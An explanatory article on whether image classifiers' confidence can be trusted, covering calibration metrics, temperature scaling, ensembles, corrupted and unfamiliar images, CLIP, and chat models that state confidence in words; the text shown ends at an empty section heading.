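# Whether image classifiers' confidence can be trusted on cluttered, mislabelled and unfamiliar images

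## What confidence, calibration, accuracy and F1 each measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as animal species or diagnoses. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of pictures that people have labelled. The classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to the class it picks. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

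People use a classifier's confidence to decide which of its answers to check. An ecologist with a million photographs from motion-triggered cameras might accept every answer with confidence above 0.95 and check the rest. A hospital can treat scans the same way, but Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a confident wrong answer that no doctor reviews could be disastrous. Whether such a threshold is safe depends on how well calibrated the classifier is on the images it is used for, which high accuracy on a test set does not guarantee.

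### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. Raw scores can be any numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Taking the exponential of each score makes every value positive, and dividing each value by their sum makes them add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the scores 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is "fox", with a confidence of 0.67.

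This arithmetic does not guarantee that classes given a probability of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time. Training pushes the probabilities in that direction, because the usual training loss (the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class) is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But Minderer and colleagues note that this guarantee assumes unlimited data. A real network is trained on a finite set of images and can fit them too closely.

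### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. The other common scores look at one class at a time. Call that class positive and everything else negative, and count the true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

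Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and pair it with specificity, the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels negative.

True negatives do not enter F1, and so F1 moves with the frequency of the class even when the classifier has not changed at all. Take one with sensitivity and specificity both 0.9 and run it on 1,000 images, half of them positive. It finds 450 of the 500 positives and raises 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 900/1,000, or 0.90. Now let only 5% of the images be positive. The classifier finds 45 of 50, but 10% of the 950 negatives makes 95 false alarms, and F1 is 90/190, or 0.47. Accuracy is 0.90 both times. In general, with class frequency $b$, sensitivity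 $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$F1 = \frac{2bs}{b(1+s) + (1-b)(1-c)}$$

F1 scores from collections with different class frequencies therefore can't be used to compare classifiers. Accuracy has the opposite weakness. On the collection with 5% positives, a program that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of zero.

With many classes, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, which gives each class equal weight. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give an example with two yes-or-no labels, one applying to half the items and the other to a tenth. A useless classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, so its macro-F1 is 0.42. Perfect answers on the rare label would raise macro-F1 above 0.8, compared with 0.59 for perfect answers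 on the common label. Rare classes therefore have the most room to raise macro-F1, and their scores also tend to be based on the fewest test images.

### The threshold that maximises F1

A yes-or-no classifier answers "positive" when its probability is above a chosen cut-off. If the probabilities are calibrated, a cut-off of one half maximises accuracy. The best cut-off for F1 is lower, and Lipton and colleagues prove that it equals half the best F1 the classifier can attain.

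F1 equals $2\,TP/(P+Q)$, where $TP$ is the number of true positives, $P$ is the number of actual positives and $Q$ is the number of images that the classifier calls positive. Suppose the classifier calls one more image positive, and that image's calibrated probability of being positive is $s$. The denominator grows by 1 either way, and the numerator grows by $2s$ on average. A fraction rises when the amount added to the numerator, divided by the amount added to the denominator, exceeds the fraction itself. So the extra call raises F1 only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1, that is, if $s > F1/2$. Calling images positive in order from most to least probable, and stopping when that condition fails, therefore gives the best attainable F1.

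A classifier whose best F1 is 0.80 should therefore label an image positive if its probability is at least 0.40, and one whose best F1 is 0.30 should use a threshold of 0.15. The threshold never exceeds 0.5. It also depends on the other images. In a large collection where all the other images have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and an image at 0.1 is labelled negative. The same image would be labelled positive if it were the most probable in its batch.

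The half-F1 rule can produce useless labels for rare and difficult classes, even though its proof is sound. Lipton and colleagues tagged biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 subject terms, tuning the thresholds for macro-F1. Their system attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, which put its threshold near 0.0002. The rule also assumes calibrated probabilities, and its threshold only determines which answer the classifier gives. A confidence threshold for human review is a separate choice with its own trade-offs.

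### Calibration, and how to draw and measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition concerns only the top class. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, explain what it leaves out with tumour grades 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same confidence in grade 1, yet the probability of grade 3 or 4 is twice as high under the second, and a doctor would want to know that. Full calibration requires every probability in the list to match its frequency. Most published figures refer to the top class, and so does "calibration" here unless the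 text states otherwise.

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and plots each bin's share of correct predictions against its average confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a dozen images.

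Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf the average confidence. Networks tend to give confidences close to 1, and bins of equal width then put most images into one or two bins. Adaptive ECE sets the bin edges so that each of $R$ bins holds the same number of predictions, which turns the weighted average into a plain one:

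$$ECE_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl|\text{acc}(r) - \text{conf}(r)\bigr|$$

In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) do this separately for the probabilities of each class, then average over the classes, so their measure covers all the probabilities in the list.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

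$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2. For a single yes-or-no event, such as "this answer is right", the score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)² and runs from 0 to 1. This version is exactly the sum of the squared calibration gap and the refinement error. The refinement error is what remains after perfect recalibration, and it is small when the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

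### Three classifiers with the same answers

Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, make identical predictions on 1,000 images, and 800 are right. They differ only in confidence. A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.80, and B assigns every answer 0.99. C assigns 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.575 to the other 400, of which 230 are right. The table uses the yes-or-no form of the Brier score. Its last column shows how many errors a person would find by checking the 400 least confident answers. For A and B, whose answers all tie, the person checks 400 at random.

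| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Errors found in 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | about 80 of 200 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.196 | about 80 of 200 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.126 | 170 of 200 |

Accuracy and F1 depend only on the predicted classes, so they are the same for all three. ECE is worse for B, whose average confidence is 0.19 above its accuracy. It is zero for both A and C, since 570/600 is 0.95 and 230/400 is 0.575, but A is no more useful than B for deciding which images to check. A's confidence matches its accuracy on average but gives no information about any particular image. Widmann and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model reports the overall proportion of each tumour grade for every patient, which makes it calibrated but highly inaccurate.

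The Brier score ranks C first. B has the same refinement error as A, 0.160, plus a calibration error of 0.19², or 0.036. C has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.126. Even C makes 30 errors among its confident answers, which a reviewer who checks only the doubtful images will miss. Finding out how many such errors there are requires a random audit, in which people label a random sample of all predictions, including the confident ones.

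### How the bins change the answer

ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Nixon and colleagues construct a case with 450 predictions at a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. Ten equal bins put everything between 0.5 and 0.6 together. The average confidence in that bin is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, which gives an ECE of 0.003, close to perfect. If the bins are half as wide, 0.52 and 0.58 fall into different bins, and the ECE of the same predictions is 0.465.

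Using more bins doesn't solve this, because each bin then holds fewer images and its accuracy depends more on chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidences around 0.8. With one image per bin, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the measured ECE is about 0.32. With ten images per bin, it still averages about 0.10. According to Minderer and colleagues, coarse bins always bias the estimate downwards, while small samples always bias it upwards. The upward bias is larger for less accurate models, so it distorts comparisons between models as well as each model's measured ECE. In their tests of one family of networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, more accurate models looked either better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

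The ranking of methods for adjusting confidence also depends on how calibration error is measured. Nixon and colleagues scored eight methods with 32 variants of calibration error, and the order changed from one variant to the next. When they varied the number of bins between 10 and 50, the rankings agreed better with equal-count bins (an average rank correlation of 0.59) than with equal-width bins (0.37). This favours adaptive ECE, which uses equal-count bins, but its rankings still change too much with the number of bins to be reliable.

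Newer work tries to measure calibration error without bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit the best recalibration they can find on one part of the data and measure how much it improves predictions on another part. The improvement is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true calibration error, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no estimator of the squared form of the error is consistent without assumptions about the data. A published ECE means little without the number and type of bins and the number of images, and a difference of a percentage point between two studies may come from the binning alone.

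### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for overconfidence uses a single number, the temperature $T$. It requires labelled images that the network did not train on, called a calibration set.

1. Train the network and leave its weights alone from then on.
2. Run it on the calibration set and store the raw scores.
3. For a trial value of $T$, divide all raw scores by $T$, apply softmax and compute the negative log-likelihood of the labels. Search for the $T$ that makes this as small as possible.
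4. In use, divide the raw scores of each new image by that $T$ before softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For the photograph with scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "fox" from 0.67 to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes never changes, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. Applying the method to classifier B in a two-class task gives $T \approx 3.3$, which turns every 0.99 into 0.80. B's confidences then match A's, but they cannot match C's, because equal scores remain equal after division.

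Guo and colleagues introduced the method for calibrating networks in 2017, when they found that newer networks, though deeper and more accurate, were not well calibrated. Earlier research, from 2005, had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network got 45% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network got only 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%, more than three times as high.

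Their explanation is based on the training loss, though they offer it as an observed association, not a proven cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence in those predictions. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities on test images got worse.

Fitting a single number removed most of the calibration error. The 110-layer network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet fell from 5.5% to 1.9%, both measured with 15 equal-width bins. More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which fits a full table of weights between classes, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5% because its thousands of weights overfit a calibration set of 5,000 images.

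Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that several of the newer families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, even after temperature scaling was applied to both groups. So we can no longer assume that an accurate network is badly calibrated. Temperature scaling is still the usual baseline. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), a critical study, describes it as the most widely deployed method of its kind.

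ECE alone is not enough to compare temperature scaling with rival methods. Replacing both of classifier C's confidence values with 0.80, for example, would keep ECE at zero but remove all the useful information in them. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks methods by how much they improve scores such as the Brier score. In its nearly 2,000 experiments, smooth adjustments, which include temperature scaling, did better than methods that use bins. Only 41 of the experiments involved images; the rest used tables of data.

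### What differs in messy pictures

Guo and colleagues assume that training, calibration and test images all come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of picture with the same class frequencies. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies a second common assumption, that each calibration image has one definite label and a prediction is correct only if it matches that label. Real image collections break these assumptions in several ways, which need different remedies.

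In a cluttered picture, an answer can count as an error although nobody made a mistake. If a photograph of a desk shows a keyboard, a monitor and a cup, and the dataset records only "keyboard", the answer "monitor" counts as wrong. Misnaming an animal half hidden in grass also counts as an error, even if a person could not name it either. Clutter may be as common in the training set as in use, and if so, calibration on ordinary held-out images already accounts for it.

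Label noise means that the recorded label is wrong, and its effect depends on which dataset contains it. In the training set, wrong labels teach the network false associations and tend to make it less confident. In the calibration set, they distort the fitted temperature because the method matches confidence to agreement with faulty labels. In the test set, they don't change the classifier, but they distort its measured performance because some correct answers count as errors. A calibrated classifier can therefore look overconfident.

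Distribution shift is a difference between the images or class frequencies in training and those in use. The images may come from a new source, such as a new scanner, another hospital or a camera in a different forest. An image from a source absent from training is out-of-distribution, even if it shows a familiar class. A temperature fitted on the old source need not be right for the new one, and according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), such adjustments do not by themselves make a classifier robust there.

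Class frequencies can also change while each class looks the same as before, and ECE can miss this completely. Suppose the earlier classifier, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. If half the images are positive, it is calibrated, because 90% of its positive calls and 90% of its negative calls are right. If only 5% of 1,000 images are positive, 45 of its 140 positive calls are right (32%), compared with 855 of its 860 negative calls. Overall accuracy still matches the confidence at 0.90, so the ECE is still zero. Measuring positive and negative calls separately gives an average gap of 0.16, weighted by the number of calls. Anyone who acts on the positive calls, such as a doctor, would be relying on answers that are wrong about two times in three despite a stated confidence of 90%.

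If an image belongs to an unseen class, meaning one missing from the classifier's list, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Its confidence still cannot fall below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of listed classes, because softmax spreads a total probability of 1 over those classes. For a two-class classifier, that minimum is 0.5. Temperature scaling cannot lower it, because raising the temperature $T$ without limit only brings confidence closer to $1/K$.

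## ImageNet classifiers on corrupted and unfamiliar photographs

Guo and colleagues fitted their temperatures on images from the same collections as their test images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) adjusted classifiers on clean photographs and then measured calibration on damaged copies of the test set.

Ovadia and colleagues used corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. Each test photograph receives one kind of corruption, such as blur, noise or compression, at one of five strengths. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds, which gave them 80 corrupted copies of the test set. The object stays in the picture and keeps its label, so any loss of accuracy comes from image quality alone.

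The study trained a 50-layer convolutional network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It compared the unadjusted networks with temperature scaling and with several methods that average many predictions. An ensemble averages the probabilities from ten networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off a random part of a single network on each of 128 passes and averages the results. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over values drawn from those ranges. On ImageNet, the study used variational inference only for the last layer.

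As the corruption got stronger, accuracy fell and ECE rose under every method. The table gives percentiles of ECE over the corrupted versions of ImageNet. For example, three quarters of the versions had a lower ECE than the 75th-percentile figure.

| Method on ImageNet | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
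| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling still beat no adjustment, but it lost most of its benefit. Guo and colleagues had used it to bring a deeper network's ECE down to 0.019 on clean ImageNet photographs, whereas here the ECE was 0.129 or higher on a quarter of the corrupted sets. The ensemble's ECE was at most 0.053 on three quarters of them, and its advantage grew as the corruption worsened. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the lower ECE at the 25th percentile (0.022 against 0.031 for the ensemble) but a much higher one at the 75th (0.180 against 0.110).

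Dropout more than halved the median ECE, but its median Brier score was worse than that of the unadjusted network.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its size alone might have explained its results. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by training single networks with twice as many filters, which were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Averaging is therefore the more likely cause. It takes more computation because every image has to pass through every network, though five networks gave most of the gain.

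### Why one temperature cannot fit clean and damaged images

Temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence present in the calibration set. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every clean image a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right. A temperature of 1.34 lowers 0.95 to 0.90, which calibrates the classifier on these images. Suppose blurring the images then lowers accuracy to 70% but unscaled confidence only to 0.90. The same temperature turns 0.90 into 0.84, which reduces the overconfidence only from 0.20 to 0.14. Calibrating the classifier on the blurred images would take a temperature of about 2.6, which would lower confidence on the clean ones to 0.76, below their accuracy of 90%.

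The example assumes that accuracy falls faster than confidence. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, offer a reason why it does. The training loss constrains a network's probabilities only on images like those in the training set. Training never penalised confident wrong answers on other kinds of image, so the network's probabilities for them can be almost anything.

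This also explains why ensembles hold up better. Networks that start from different random weights end up giving similar probabilities for images like those in the training set, but they can differ on other images. If one network gives a blurred animal 0.95 for fox and another gives it 0.95 for dog, the average is about 0.5 for each. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most on the images where the networks differ, and nobody has to label those images first. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all ten networks share, which is presumably why the ensemble's ECE also rose with corruption severity.

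### Newer architectures lose calibration more slowly

Both 2019 networks were ordinary convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Two years later, Minderer and colleagues repeated the corruption test on a much wider range of models. The model families included BiT (very large convolutional networks), SimCLR (convolutional networks that first learn from unlabelled images) and ResNeXt-WSL (trained on social media pictures with hashtags as labels). Two other families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, cut the picture into patches instead of sliding filters across it, and learn how to combine information from all the patches.

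On clean ImageNet photographs, the best of these models had very low expected calibration error (ECE). A small ViT got 19.4% of the images wrong with an ECE of 0.010, and a large ViT got 11.8% wrong with an ECE of 0.017. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

Corrupting the images reversed the effect of model size on calibration. As the corruption became more severe, expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose, but it rose more slowly for the larger models in most families, and more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. In the three strongest families, ECE changed much less than the error rate did. Minderer and colleagues conclude that for some of these models, losing accuracy on corrupted images is probably a bigger practical problem than losing calibration.

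They also used three test sets of new pictures. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that people can recognise but that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on these three sets. The comparison on ImageNet-A may be unfair to convolutional families, since its makers chose the pictures because a convolutional network misclassified them.

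It is less certain why ViT and MLP-Mixer do better. Size does not explain it, because BiT models did not match a ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration at any size tested. Nor does the amount of pretraining (training on a large general collection before ImageNet). A small BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million images had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.0182 for 12.8 million images and 0.0185 for 300 million. The kind of pretraining may matter more, since SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL were worse calibrated than conventionally trained networks of the same accuracy. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture, but this remains a guess because they compared existing models that differ in many ways at once.

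Minderer and colleagues compared whole architectures and found that those well calibrated on clean images tended to remain so on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues applied several remedies to the same network and found that better calibration on clean images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. These findings seem contradictory because the two groups compared different things. A remedy fitted on clean images can work very well on those images and fail on others.

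A low ECE on corrupted images can be misleading. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent models were underconfident on clean photographs, so their calibration seemed to improve as corruption got worse and accuracy fell towards their confidence. After temperature scaling on clean images, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other models. The underconfidence probably came from label smoothing, a training method that moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to all the others. Models trained this way look well calibrated at the severity where their accuracy has fallen to match their confidence.

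When doubtful images are sent to a person, a small difference in calibration can matter less than a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the combined cost of errors and human checks for two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower cost unless people checked more than about 70% of the images. This result is weak evidence about older networks on damaged images, where differences in ECE can be ten times as large.

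### Unfamiliar members of familiar classes

Sharp, well-lit pictures can also differ from the training set in content. Li and Hoiem trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on photographs of 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds. They tested it on 5 dog breeds and 3 cat breeds that were not in the training set, so the correct answer was still either cat or dog. They made similar splits for two more tasks. In one, the network was trained to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59 and tested on younger and older faces. In the other, it was trained to sort animals into mammals, birds, fishes and "herptiles" (reptiles and amphibians), with half of the kinds in each group left out of training.

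In each cell, the first number is for familiar images and the second for unfamiliar ones.

| Task | Error rate | ECE, one network | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1.6% / 9.5% | 0.010 / 0.078 | 0.004 / 0.060 | 0.002 / 0.042 |
| Gender from faces | 2.8% / 14.7% | 0.013 / 0.109 | 0.004 / 0.087 | 0.009 / 0.077 |
| Animal group | 10.4% / 29.1% | 0.048 / 0.187 | 0.012 / 0.118 | 0.024 / 0.080 |

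A rough calculation from these numbers supports the claim that accuracy falls faster than confidence. If all the calibration error in the cat-and-dog task is overconfidence, the unadjusted network's average confidence fell by about one percentage point, from about 0.994 on familiar breeds to about 0.983 on unfamiliar ones, while its accuracy fell by eight. In the gender task, answers with a confidence of at least 0.99 were 12 times as likely to be wrong for faces from an unfamiliar age group as for faces from a familiar one.

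Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature for images that a detector scored as more unusual. When they fitted the weight given to this score on held-out familiar images, it usually came out as zero, because those images contained too little novelty to reveal any benefit from the adjustment. When they added unfamiliar faces to the fitting set, the method beat both plain temperature scaling and the ensemble on negative log-likelihood. They recommend collecting a small calibration set from a different source than the training images. They also found that a somewhat higher temperature than the fitted one would have helped on unfamiliar images, with only slightly worse results on familiar ones.

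Some changes of source do less harm. In a fourth task, the network learned to detect 20 kinds of object in one collection of Flickr photographs and was then tested on another. ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.010. The two collections had been gathered in similar ways.

### Classifiers that match pictures with text

Since 2021 many people have used zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, does this with an image network and a text network trained together on pictures and their accompanying text. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a fox". CLIP measures how similar the photograph is to each description, and softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP was well calibrated on ImageNet for a model of its accuracy.

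CLIP's calibration varies a lot on specialised subjects. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for zero-shot CLIP on some of the classes in each of ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 74.3% and its ECE averaged 4.43%. ECE was only 1.60% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but 6.55% on aircraft models and 9.12% on satellite images. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences, since CLIP got 64% of the satellite images right and only 36% of the aircraft.

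Attempts to make CLIP more accurate often worsen its calibration. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the numbers that encode the class descriptions, separately for each unlabelled test image, so that the probabilities on different crops of the image become more concentrated on one class. This tends to raise confidence whether or not the answer is right. *A-TPT* (2025) confirms that the method increases accuracy but often increases calibration error too, through overconfidence. Later versions, such as C-TPT, try to limit this error. In *Prompting without Panic* (2025), C-TPT had an average ECE of 5.82% over 11 datasets, and a new method reduced it to 4.05% with about the same accuracy.

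*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tests a correction for five methods that adapt CLIP during testing, using ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches. The correction spreads out the adapted model's probabilities until they are, on average, about as uncertain as CLIP's were before adaptation. This gave the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for all five methods, which suggests that much of the error added by adaptation comes from the confidence it introduces. However, the original CLIP is a good reference only to the extent that it is well calibrated on those images.

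Not all models of this type behave like CLIP. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared several of them on photographs of everyday postures. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, which are trained with a softmax across descriptions, were nearly calibrated with one shared temperature. SigLIP, which is trained to score each image-text pair independently, was not, and may need its own temperature.

### Chat models that state a confidence in words

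A multimodal chat model accepts pictures and answers in text. If the user asks for its confidence, it can write a number such as "90%" after its answer. A program can also read the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text (tokens) in its answer, but these aren't available for many commercial models, so their users have only the written number. Researchers compute expected calibration error (ECE) from both figures, although neither is a classifier's probability over a fixed list of classes.

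*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) repeated the corruption test on three older commercial models: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers added noise, blur or compression to pictures at five strengths and asked the models questions about them. On easy questions, average stated confidence was above accuracy for every model at every strength, and it stayed fairly stable as accuracy fell. In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With noise added, it said nothing was unusual about the sheep, again with 95% confidence. On harder questions, ECE rose clearly with every kind of corruption. The researchers had to check each answer by hand, so they used only 36 easy pictures and 29 hard ones, and a single picture can change accuracy by about three percentage points. They also left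 out refusals, which became more common on badly damaged images and may have replaced wrong guesses for some models.

Stated confidence has improved in some newer models. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested ten models on exam questions, mathematics and factual questions about pictures. On the factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy (66.5% and 67.1%), but o4-mini's ECE was 0.069 and GPT-4.1's was 0.275. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to training that lets o4-mini and the larger o3 work with the image while reasoning. Only these two models had such training, and both came from the same company, so other differences could be responsible. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, o4-mini was much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.388. None of these tests involved classifying photographs,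 a task with shorter answers and a known list of options.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) covers a task closer to ordinary classification. Ferdous took 100 photographs of food, gave each one four possible names, and damaged the pictures in six ways at three strengths. Most of the results are for Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model small enough to run on a home computer. It got 99% right on the clean pictures and at least 87% under every strength of compression, motion blur, glare, tilt and loss of resolution. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model's average stated confidence was still 0.87. Its confidence based on token probabilities fell by only 0.06.

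In the same experiment, a temperature that improved calibration on clean pictures worsened it on very dark ones. The model was underconfident on clean pictures, with confidence of about 0.90 and accuracy of 0.99. The fitted temperature of 0.5 raised confidence and reduced ECE on these pictures from 0.090 to 0.002. On the very dark pictures, confidence was already far too high, and raising it further increased ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

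Ferdous argues that token probabilities are still the better guide to which answers need checking. He measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On clean pictures, token probabilities scored 0.92 and stated confidence scored 0.49, but only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so this comparison depends on a single error. The results under strong glare are firmer evidence because there were 13 errors, and token probabilities again did better (0.91 against 0.69). On the darkest pictures, which produced 78 errors, token probabilities lost their advantage (0.62 against 0.68).

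Other models' token probabilities are less useful. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer and larger model in the same family, had a token confidence of about 0.999 throughout a set of questions about photographs. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5's average token confidence fell from 99.7% to 98.5% while its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, token confidence stayed at or near 100% for six of the eight with available token probabilities, however corrupted the input was.

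That benchmark corrupts several kinds of input, so its figures do not isolate the effect of corrupted images. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), in which four models rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, has the same limitation. When the researchers corrupted text, pictures and sound together, average ECE rose from 5.8% to 10.5%, and the share of wrong answers with a "high" rating rose from 17% to 32%.

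### Clutter is a different kind of difficulty

Blur, noise and darkness affect the whole picture without changing what is in it, so these experiments can't show what happens to confidence when part of an object is hidden, when the background is unusual, or when a picture contains several objects but has only one label. The photographs in ObjectNet, a test set of household objects, were taken with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints, but the set is best known for its results on accuracy. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) addresses confidence more directly. It masks objects in a picture to create different degrees of visual uncertainty, and aims to make a chat model's stated confidence reflect them.

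Hidden objects and extra objects may well have opposite effects on calibration. Covering most of a dog removes evidence, much as blur does, and a network trained on few half-hidden dogs could remain confident in a wrong answer. Putting a cat next to the dog adds evidence for a second reasonable answer, so softmax divides the probability between them. If each gets 0.5 and the recorded label is "dog" half the time, accuracy on such pictures is low but the classifier is perfectly calibrated. An experiment that groups both changes as clutter could average out the two effects and show no change in ECE. To detect them, it would have to vary hidden and extra objects separately and record confidence as well as accuracy.

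## Eight classification tasks with real changes of equipment, hospital and place

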